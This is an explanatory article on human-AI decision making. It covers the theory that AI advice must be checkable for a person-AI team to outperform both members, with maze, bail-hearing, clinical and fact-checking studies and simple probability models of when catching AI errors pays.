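# Verifiability of AI advice and complementary human-AI performance

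## What checking AI advice means and what counts as a better team

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Judges, doctors and programmers work this way, as does anyone who asks a chatbot a question and acts on the reply. The usual hope is that the person and the AI will correct each other's mistakes, but in experiments this happens less often than one might expect. One proposed explanation is that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone mainly when the person can check the AI's advice.

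Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a particular answer is correct. This differs from judging how reliable the AI is in general. Someone who knows that a system is right nine times out of ten has a good reason to trust it, but still does not know whether the answer they are looking at is correct.

### A maze and a bail hearing

Some advice is easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed people mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was the true exit. A simulated AI named an exit and, for some participants, also drew a path to it. A participant who can follow the path from start to exit without meeting a wall knows the answer is right, whether or not they trust the AI. Without the path, they can only check the answer by solving the maze, and the largest mazes were 50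 by 50 squares. The path reduces the time and mental effort a person needs to find out whether the AI's answer is correct.

The check is better at confirming a right suggestion than at ruling out a wrong one. A path that runs through a wall proves only that this route fails, since another route might lead to the same exit. In these mazes such a path always meant a wrong exit, because the researchers gave one to every wrong suggestion. Even then, the participant still has to find the true exit unaided. Fok and Weld (2023) theorize in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a team only so far as they allow checking, and they describe the maze as verifiable on one side only.

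In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomized trial in which the judge saw the output of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in only some cases. The tool uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these three scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

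The judge could confirm the person's age and criminal record and redo the arithmetic. That would show that the recommendation follows from these facts, but not whether the person will commit a crime after release. What happens later answers this only partly, because when the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the same person would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

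The judge can only trust or distrust the score, and the grounds for trust are modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review of six pretrial risk tools whose AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly picked person who went on to offend (or to miss court) than to a randomly picked person who did not. Coin tossing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Most such tools are older statistical formulas and count as AI only in a broad sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that the judge may notice things missing from the recorded data, such as remorse, but may also react to fatigue or to a defendant's manner. At the hearing, the judge cannot tell for sure which of these explains a disagreement with the score.

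In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25 percent when the judge had. The advice therefore influenced some decisions, but the judge's rate of wrong classifications stayed the same. This is weak support for the idea that advice nobody can check does little for accuracy, because poor advice would have had the same effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

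### Beating one member or beating both

Researchers use two standards for calling a team better, and results that look contradictory often rest on different ones. Human augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it. Complementary performance is stricter, requiring the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, write *H*, *AI* and *HAI* for the performance of the person, the AI and the two combined. Augmentation is then *HAI* > *H*, and complementary performance, which they call human-AI synergy, is *HAI* > max(*H*, *AI*).

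They illustrate the gap with accuracy figures from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The column of averages is calculated directly from those figures.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Average of the two | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 77% | 90% |

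In the hotel review task, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points. This is augmentation, and a developer could truthfully advertise it. But participants overall overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so accepting every recommendation would have given them a higher score, 73 percent. In the bird task, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

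Which standard matters depends on whether the AI could act alone. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, as in a bail hearing, augmentation may be enough. Where the AI could act alone and would outperform the team, involving a person needs another justification, such as avoiding rare but very serious errors. Performance need not mean accuracy, and Fok and Weld also count a team as better if it reaches its decisions with fewer resources.

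Psychologists who study human groups use a similar pair of standards. A group shows weak synergy when it scores above the average of its members working alone, and strong synergy when it scores above its best member. Complementary performance is strong synergy in a group of two. Augmentation corresponds only loosely to weak synergy, because it compares the pair with the person alone rather than with the average of the two members. On the hotel reviews, a pair that scored 60 percent would have improved on the person's score but fallen below the average of 64. A pair that scored 79 percent on the birds would have beaten the average but done worse than the person alone.

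Human groups do not reliably reach either standard. Meslec, Curseu and colleagues (2014), in *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, had 146 students rank twelve items by their importance for survival, first individually and then in groups. Groups told directly how to decide did not beat their members' average. In a second study, with 333 students and fifteen items, groups free to choose their own method scored about 2.5 points below their best member on average. Groups shown an example of a successful group that built on its most capable member scored about 3 points above their best member on average. Scores varied widely within each condition.

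Strong synergy does occur. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked people to work out a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and offered a hypothesis about the code, which the experimenters marked right or wrong. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. The two tasks differ in many ways, including how easily members can check a proposal. They can test part of a proposed code against the equations, but when they argue that a compass should rank above a blanket, they can hardly prove it.

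### Demonstrability and the rule that truth wins

The name for this difference is demonstrability: the degree to which someone who knows the correct answer can show others that it is correct. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the idea in 1980 in work on six-person groups, and Laughlin and Alan Ellis developed it in 1986 with mathematical problems. An answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, and Fok and Weld restate in slightly different words:

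1. The members share a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
2. The members have enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
4. A member who has the correct answer has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

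The maze with a drawn path meets all four conditions. Everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall, the whole maze is visible, someone who could not have solved it can still follow the line, and the line demonstrates the solution. If the AI only names an exit, the fourth condition fails because the AI has not shown that its answer is correct. The bail hearing fails the second condition because the defendant's file does not contain enough information to determine the answer, so no group member can work it out and demonstrate it to the others.

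Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree that depends on the task and on the group members' abilities and motivation. The same algebraic proof may settle a question for one reader and not help another. A description of AI advice as checkable therefore needs to specify who can check it.

Demonstrability changes how a group reaches its answer. On problems where a correct answer is easy to demonstrate, such as algebra, one correct member is usually enough to bring the group to the right solution, a pattern Laughlin and his colleagues called "truth wins". On vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, where a correct answer is harder to demonstrate, a correct member needs the support of a second, a pattern known as "truth-supported wins". On questions that no member can settle by demonstration, the group tends to adopt the larger faction's answer.

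The reason is that, as *The more the merrier?* explains, people who failed to solve a problem of low demonstrability may also fail to see that somebody else has solved it. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* draws on group studies in which the strength of a member's argument predicted whether the majority was persuaded, while the member's confidence and merely stating the correct answer did not. An AI that gives a recommendation and a confidence score offers roughly the two things that did not predict persuasion. A pair of one person and one AI also has no third member to support a correct answer, so on questions of general knowledge, outside evidence such as a trusted source may have to provide that support.

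A task is called intellective if it has an answer that a group member can show to be correct. Judgmental tasks ask for an evaluation or a matter of taste, so they have no such answer, and a group succeeds at them by reaching agreement. Jury decisions are the standard example of judgmental tasks, although Levine and Smith allow that one verdict may be correct in some absolute sense even if the jurors cannot prove it. Fok and Weld also classify predicting reoffending as judgmental, but the label fits awkwardly because whether a released person commits a crime is a matter of fact. Checking AI advice depends on whether the person can establish the answer when the decision is due.

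A single task can also contain both kinds. In one of Laughlin's experiments, groups tried to discover a secret rule, such as "diamonds", by playing cards and learning whether each card fitted. They could demonstrate whether a proposed rule agreed with the cards already on the table, but not which of several surviving rules to test next, and on that choice they often went with the majority. Tasks of the same kind can also differ in other ways. *The Task Space* gives the example of a crossword and an algebraic equation, which are both intellective but call for quite different knowledge and reasoning.

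### Errors of reliance and kinds of explanation

A person who cannot tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice can make two errors. One is overreliance, or accepting incorrect advice, as when a participant picks the AI's exit even though the drawn path runs through a wall. The other is underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, as when a participant disregards a sound path and picks another exit.

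Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as the percentage of wrong AI suggestions that people accept. Comparing these percentages across tasks requires care, because a participant who ignores the AI and guesses will match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time when there are four exits to choose from, and half the time when there are two options. A person can also overrely by this measure without being at fault. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 60 percent of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. When the AI errs, the person counts as overrelying, even though deferring was the sensible policy. Fok and Weld would prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

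Developers often add explanations in the hope of reducing both errors. An evidence-bearing explanation contains material the person can use to check whether the answer is true, such as a source passage, a path through a maze or a proof. A rationale-only explanation gives the AI's reason for its answer but nothing to check the answer against. The two can look alike on the screen, as a pair of examples from Fok and Weld shows. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a biographical text that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the text can confirm the answer from that sentence.

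In the second example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. But the review ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlighting accurately shows how the AI reached its answer, the reader still has to read the whole review to discover that the answer is wrong. This kind of highlighting is a feature-importance explanation, which shows which parts of the input most influenced the AI's output. In the bail case, the equivalent would be a note that earlier convictions most influenced the score.

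Even good evidence does not guarantee a better team. A person may accept the answer about Einstein without reading the highlighted sentence. Another may trace the suggested path through the maze, find the wall, and then choose a different wrong exit. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a person can check the advice, whether the person does check it, and whether the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. Final accuracy alone does not show whether people neglected to check the advice or had nothing to check it against.

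## The argument that advice must be checkable to make a team better than both its members

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld published their theory in 2023 and revised it in 2024 to explain why experiments on AI explanations had produced conflicting results. The explanations improved people's decisions in some experiments, but in others they made no difference or led people to accept more wrong advice. Fok and Weld propose that explanations help a person and an AI achieve complementary performance only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. The theory concerns AI-advised decisions on individual cases. Explanations that do not help with those decisions may still help engineers debug a model or regulators audit one.

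### Accepting, ignoring and checking

The argument starts with a person who must decide whether any route leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. If an AI answers "yes" without showing a route, the person can check the answer only by solving the maze, so the advice saves no work. Without checking, the person can accept every answer, making the team exactly as accurate as the AI, or ignore every answer, making it exactly as accurate as the person, but neither policy makes the team more accurate than both.

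Switching between the two policies at random does not help either. In the bird experiment described earlier, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, so a person who followed the AI on a random half of the images would score about 77 percent. For the team to beat both members, the person has to accept advice that corrects their mistakes more readily than advice that would cause new ones.

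A drawn path makes this possible, because the person can accept the answer when the path is sound and work on the maze only when it is not. The AI does not have to be more accurate than the person. Fok and Weld give a numerical example in which two people gain from an AI that is usually wrong, because they can recognise when it is right. Checking paths may also save time, even for someone who could solve every maze unaided.

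### Slow to find, quick to check

Fok and Weld compare such tasks to NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a method that always solves these problems quickly, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, while checking one requires looking at each link only once. Computer scientists call the finished colouring a certificate. The path through the maze serves the same purpose, since the work of checking it grows only with its length.

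The comparison is loose, because solving a maze is not NP-complete, and a computer can do it by visiting each square at most once. The difference in effort still applies to a person, who may need minutes to find a route and seconds to follow one.

Certifying algorithms offer a closer parallel. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe programs that return a witness with every answer, meaning an easily checked proof that this particular answer is correct. A bug partly prompted this work. In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a network that their software had declared impossible to draw without crossing links, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher needed some days to find the error, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its user can easily check. McConnell and colleagues add that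 the user must understand why the witness proves the answer.

### What one piece of evidence can settle

The examples of Einstein's birthplace and the film review both use highlighted text, but one sentence can establish a birthplace, whereas whether a review is positive depends on the whole review. Fok and Weld conclude from these examples that the type of explanation does not determine its usefulness.

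The same difference explains why a path gives only a one-sided check. The AI can show that an exit is reachable by giving one path, but it would have to rule out every path to show that the exit is unreachable.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit closest to the start by path length. If the AI names an exit and draws a path to it, they expect no complementary performance, because the person still has to find the shortest paths to the other two. If the AI draws the shortest paths to all three exits, they expect the team to beat both its members. Both predictions are conjectures. In the second case, a viewer can confirm that the three paths are valid and compare their lengths, but can't see whether each is the shortest possible. If the paths measure 20, 25 and 30 squares, the second exit may still have an undrawn path of 18. The three paths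 therefore show which exit is closest only to someone who already trusts the AI to have found the shortest ones.

A real proof exists. Adapted to a maze in which every square is reachable, the conditions that McConnell and colleagues give for shortest paths work as follows. The AI writes 0 on the starting square and a positive whole number on every other square. The person then checks two things:

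1. The numbers on any two squares joined by an open passage differ by at most one.
2. Every square except the start has a neighbour, through an open passage, whose number is exactly one lower.

If both conditions hold, each number is the length of the shortest route from the start to its square. The first condition means that a route of ten steps cannot reach a number above 10, so no route is shorter than the number at its end. The second means that a person on a square marked 10 can step down through 9, 8 and so on to the start, so a route of that length exists. The person then only has to compare the numbers at the three exits.

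A proof that no route exists is simpler. The AI shades an area that contains the entrance but not the exit, and the person checks that no open passage leads out of it. The one-sidedness comes from the explanation, and a different explanation can remove it. But in a maze of 50 by 50 squares, checking every number means looking at 2,500 of them, which a computer can do instantly but which takes a person so long that they might well prefer to guess.

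### Partial checks, chance and misleading reasons

Partial checking can still be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that an AI which highlighted only 90 percent of the path might still save enough effort to produce complementary performance, since the person would have to find only the last stretch. They therefore treat checkability as a spectrum that depends on the task, the explanation, how the screen presents it and what the reader knows. A person's willingness to make the effort also matters, and Vasconcelos and colleagues analyse this as a cost-benefit decision.

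No explanation can make advice fully checkable when the outcome depends partly on chance. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The loan officer could check every figure in both files and still not know which recommendation was correct.

Feature-importance explanations seldom confirm an AI's answer, but they sometimes reveal that it is wrong. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this rarely improves team performance, for two reasons. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so the highlighting raises no suspicion. It may also be right for a wrong reason. The patient may have cancer despite the misplaced highlight, and a doctor who rejects the diagnosis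 because of the highlight makes a mistake. A doctor who rejects only the explanation still has to read the scan from scratch and saves no time.

### Why checkability matters more than faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision, although many researchers have treated it as the main requirement and an unfaithful explanation can feel deceptive.

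They argue that an explanation can help someone check an answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the answer was found. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and justify it afterwards by slow reasoning. If the justification is sound, a listener can still use it to confirm that the answer is right. Similarly, the user of a certifying algorithm does not need to know how the program computed a witness to check an answer with it. They also argue that a faithful explanation can be useless for checking. A display of all the numerical weights in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to check a prediction.

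The argument is persuasive for a single decision, but Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may teach a person over time what an AI can and cannot do. That knowledge helps when the person cannot check the next answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. They disagree with Fok and Weld about checkability, as discussed below.

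### A person and an AI as a group of two

Fok and Weld trace their idea to the four conditions for demonstrability in human groups. AI advice can fail when any of these conditions is not met. For example, the person and the AI may lack a shared system, as when the explanation consists of model weights and the person thinks in terms of symptoms. The case may contain too little information, as with the two loans. Or the person may not know enough to recognise a correct solution, since even a drawn path means nothing to someone who does not know that walls block the way.

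The fourth condition is that a member who has the correct answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In a human group, this places the burden on the person who is right. An AI can easily produce pages of supporting material, so lack of motivation and time is mainly a problem for the person who has to read it.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. Members of a human group can outvote or persuade one another, but in a human-AI team the person alone decides and bears the responsibility. Fok and Weld also note that the less demonstrable a task is, the more members a group needs to reach a good answer, and a person with one AI is a group of only two. A second adviser may help by arguing against the first. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 percent of the time after hearing two opposed human debaters and 74 percent after hearing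 a single human consultant, but debate had no detectable advantage when AI systems gave the arguments.

Most of the systems Fok and Weld discuss also give one fixed explanation and cannot respond to objections, and dialogue seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to a pool of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Conversation raised their accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points with the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 24 with the stronger, GPT-4o. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, where it had no correct answer for them to adopt. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the gains to drawing out useful material, catching errors and judging when to rely on the model. The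 result suggests that a theory built around a single recommendation leaves out some of what a conversation offers, but it does not show that people can do without checking for errors, since that is one of the sources of the gains.

The parallel also leaves out time. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, argue that the original account of demonstrability is poorly suited to lasting teams whose members differ in expertise and work on complex tasks. A doctor who uses the same diagnostic system every day is part of roughly this kind of team.

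### Whether the theory is a tautology

Fok and Weld admit that their theory "may appear self-evident". They reply that most research on explanations has pursued other goals, such as faithfulness, and that most explanations do not allow checking. This is a good defence of the theory's usefulness, but half of the theory is still little more than arithmetic. If a person can tell without error or effort which of the AI's answers are correct, the team will beat both members as long as each is sometimes right where the other is wrong.

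The other half, that explanations fail to produce complementary performance when they do not allow checking, could turn out to be false. It is circular only if researchers call an explanation checkable because the team did well. This could have happened in Fok and Weld's table of published studies, because they classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

A separate measure of checkability removes the circularity. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one for the justifications that language models give with their answers. A rater judges whether an answer is correct, once from the answer alone and once with the justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the rater judged it rightly without the justification. The score is the average of the rater's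 accuracy in the four groups when the justification is available:

*v* = ¼ (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + *v*<sub>3</sub> + *v*<sub>4</sub>)

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a rater who accepts all its answers will also be right 90 percent of the time. On this measure the same rater scores 0.5, no better than chance, because the measure gives the two groups of wrong answers the same weight as the two groups of correct ones.

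Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, and the difference came mainly from their wrong answers. Three language models did the rating. In a separate test on competition mathematics, 19 undergraduates judged answers correctly 83.6 percent of the time without a justification and 80.9 percent with one. An AI can therefore become more accurate without becoming easier to check, and researchers can measure accuracy and ease of checking separately before they look at any team's results.

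*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) reports a correlation between checkability and team performance, though only in all-AI teams. A panel of ten models tried to tell correct team reasoning from incorrect reasoning on eight benchmarks. The better the panel did on a benchmark, the more teams tended to outperform their strongest member on it (rank correlation 0.90). This is suggestive evidence at most, because it comes from only eight benchmarks and no team had human members. The researchers also did not vary checkability within a task, so some other difference between the benchmarks may explain the correlation.

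### Gains from knowing when the AI tends to err

Besides always accepting advice or always ignoring it, a person can accept it in some kinds of case and not in others. A camera's automatic exposure, for example, is usually accurate but can fail in unusual scenes such as snow. Experienced photographers override it there because they recognise a kind of picture for which the camera tends to choose badly, even though they have not checked its setting for the particular picture they are taking.

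The camera is Fok and Weld's own example, and they accept that conditioning on the particular case in this way can produce complementary performance. A person can also condition on the recommendation itself. If an AI rarely raises false alarms but often misses real problems, the person can accept its alarms and focus on the cases it has cleared. Relying on overall past accuracy alone cannot produce complementary performance, because it means always following the same member. Fok and Weld claim, more narrowly, that an explanation rarely adds anything to these policies unless it lets the person check the recommendation.

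In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for combining team members' calibrated probabilities will in some settings do worse than the least accurate member, unless it essentially always follows the same member. Each member gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and is calibrated if, for example, the answer is "yes" in 90 percent of the cases where they give a probability of 90 percent. The exception is that the rule can safely follow a different member when that member is completely certain.

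The table below gives an invented set of 200 cases in which both the person and the AI are calibrated.

| Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Cases | Cases where "yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Each member alone is right in 150 cases, or 75 percent. Following the more confident member means answering "yes" in all 20 cases where they disagree. That answer is always wrong, so accuracy falls to 70 percent. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. But someone who has learned from past cases that the answer is "no" when the members disagree is right in 160 cases, or 80 percent, and beats both members without checking any answers.

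The theorem partly supports Fok and Weld. Checking can make one member certain enough to overrule the other safely, as when a person traces a path to the exit. A team can also succeed by knowing how its members' errors are related, but this requires records of past cases with known outcomes. Bail judges cannot collect complete records because they never learn what detained defendants would have done if released.

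Guo and colleagues challenge the narrower claim about explanations. They point out that an AI computes its explanation from the case and its own prediction, so an ideal reasoner who has both learns nothing new from it. This applies even to the maze, which already contains the path. Explanations must therefore help by making this information easier to use for people with limited time and ability. An explanation can do this by letting people check the advice, but it might also draw their attention to an important detail or reveal that the model is unreliable.

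Fok and Weld's evidence is weaker than their argument. In a reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, words highlighted by the AI raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but randomly highlighted words raised it by about 7. Most of the gain may have had little to do with which words the AI chose. The comparison is also with people who saw no explanation, so it shows human augmentation, while the theory is about a team outperforming both the person and the AI.

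Riedl and Weidmann provide a clearer case of complementary performance without effective checking. They reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or solved logic problems, some with AI advice and explanations but no dialogue. On average, the teams did better than both people alone and the AI alone, but on every item the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right, and amounted to 21 to 38 percent of the gain possible from always choosing the better of the person's answer and the AI's.

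This counts against the broad claim that only checkable advice lets a team beat both its members. It is compatible with the claim about explanations, because teams in the same experiment beat both their members when the AI gave its recommendation and confidence score without an explanation. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the teams' advantage held for the sentiment tasks but not for the logic problems.

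*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that a record of complementary performance is evidence that a team is a reliable source of a given kind of prediction. Such a record can justify relying on an answer that nobody can check. But when the gains came from people deferring to the AI, as in Bansal's experiment, Riedl and Weidmann expect people's accuracy to change with the AI's error rate. A team's record with one model may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance with the next.

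## Probability models of when catching errors pays

How much a team gains from catching the AI's errors depends on how often each member is right and on whether they fail in the same cases. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a task of sorting images into 1,000 categories. The AI classifies only 10 percent of the images correctly. Two people, Avery and Blake, classify 80 percent and 50 percent correctly when working alone. The AI's explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right, so they accept its answer in those cases and otherwise classify the image themselves.

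Avery gets 10 percent of the images right by accepting the AI's answer and 80 percent of the remaining 90 percent right by working alone, for a total of 82 percent. Blake reaches 55 percent in the same way. Each team is more accurate than either of its members alone, even though the AI is rarely right. Blake gains more because the AI's correct answers replace more of Blake's mistakes.

The calculation assumes that Avery is equally accurate on the images the AI gets right and the images it gets wrong. The team would stay at 80 percent if the AI were right only on images that Avery can classify anyway, and would reach 90 percent if it were right only on images that Avery gets wrong.

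### The accuracy of a team that checks imperfectly

Most people accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice. The following formula extends the example to them. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it uses five quantities:

- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right.
- *t* is the rate at which the person accepts right advice.
- *f* is the rate at which the person accepts wrong advice.
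- *h*<sub>1</sub> is how often the person alone is right in the cases where the AI is right.
- *h*<sub>0</sub> is how often the person alone is right in the cases where the AI is wrong.

A person who rejects the advice answers alone, so the team's accuracy is

*at* + *a*(1 − *t*)*h*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*h*<sub>0</sub>

The terms cover right advice that the person accepts, right advice that the person rejects but reaches the same answer anyway, and wrong advice that the person rejects and corrects. The formula assumes that acceptance does not depend on whether the person's own answer would have been right, both among cases where the AI is right and among cases where it is wrong. This independence assumption can easily fail, since someone who could have solved a problem is probably better at spotting a wrong solution to it.

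The team beats the AI when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*h*<sub>0</sub> > *a*(1 − *t*)(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)

The left side counts the AI's errors that the person corrects, and the right side counts the right answers that the person replaces with a mistake. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is zero, the team cannot beat the AI however well the person spots errors, because the person never finds the right answer instead. The team beats the person when

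*at*(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) > (1 − *a*)*f* *h*<sub>0</sub>

which means that the AI corrects more of the person's mistakes than it causes.

Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and the person accepts 95 percent of its right advice and 30 percent of its wrong advice. Working alone, the person is right in 70 percent of the cases the AI gets right and in 50 percent of those it gets wrong, or 66 percent overall. Together they are right 85.8 percent of the time, more often than either alone. The table shows what happens if the AI improves and the person's four rates stay the same.

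| AI alone | Person alone | Team | Share of right advice the person could reject before the team fell behind the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.0% | 85.8% | 29% |
| 95% | 69.0% | 95.3% | 6.1% |
| 99% | 69.8% | 97.9% | 1.2% |

When the AI is 95 percent accurate, the person still catches 70 percent of its errors, but it makes few. Corrections add 1.75 percentage points to the team's accuracy and mistaken rejections subtract 1.4, so the team gains very little. With the 99 percent AI, the team does worse than the AI alone. As the AI improves, the person therefore has to check its answers more accurately for the team to benefit, and above all reject fewer right ones. Even a person who caught every wrong answer would make the team less accurate than the AI alone once the AI passed about 97 percent, if they still rejected one right answer in twenty.

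*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with the help of a probability estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. People with this advice were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3 percent of the time. People did better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident. In a second round, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9 percent, 1.6 points higher than the AI alone.

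Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The best arrangement still left some statements to people, but it was negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### What people do when they disagree with the AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach similar conditions without modelling how people decide. They consider yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a scan shows a lesion, and compare the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision. Synergy is again complementary performance, with the first judgment standing for the person alone. They define two kinds of correction:

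- Human correction holds if the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision sides with the person against the AI.
- Algorithmic correction holds if the person's first judgment is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision sides with the AI against the person.

Their main theorem covers teams that always keep an answer when the person and the AI agree on it. Such a team achieves synergy exactly when both kinds of correction hold. This is proved by counting the cases where the person prevailed, since only in those can the team's score differ from the AI's. The team beats the AI if the AI was wrong in more of those cases than it was right. The same reasoning applies to beating the person. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

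Researchers can use the theorem to decide what to count, but not to predict which teams will succeed. Campagner and colleagues apply it to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The last two columns give the number of decisions in which clinicians kept their first judgment against the AI's advice.

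| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept a right judgment against wrong advice | Kept a wrong judgment against right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
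| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Synergy occurred in the last three studies, where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI advantage can lead people to rely on the AI too much and correct it less.

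The counts fit better with clinicians being stubborn than with their being deferential. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians kept 85 to 91 percent of their right judgments when the AI wrongly disagreed, a higher share than in two of the three successful studies, but they also kept 59 to 84 percent of their wrong judgments when the AI was right. A stronger AI also makes human correction harder even if clinicians' behavior stays the same, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements. Because the studies used different tasks, comparing them cannot show that a stronger AI would have changed how the same clinicians behaved.

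The X-ray study also shows that the theorem's condition on agreement is not essential. The clinicians changed 26 diagnoses on which they and the AI had agreed, 16 of them for the worse. Campagner and colleagues prove more generally that synergy occurs when the net gain from each kind of correction exceeds the net harm from changing agreed diagnoses. In this study the net harm was six decisions, far less than either gain.

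Stubbornness is common in other data too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets, including the colorectal data, with more than 41,000 human decisions in total. When the AI was right and the person wrong (21 percent of cases), people adopted the advice only 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person right (13 percent of cases), people kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. By a rough calculation from these averages, the team is four or five percentage points more accurate than the person alone and three or four points less accurate than the AI alone, although some individual teams did beat the AI.

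Berger and colleagues use a formula that matches the one above when *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are equal. They measure the acceptance rates only where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, so they do not need to assume that acceptance is unrelated to whether the person would have been right.

### Why the accuracy of each member is not enough

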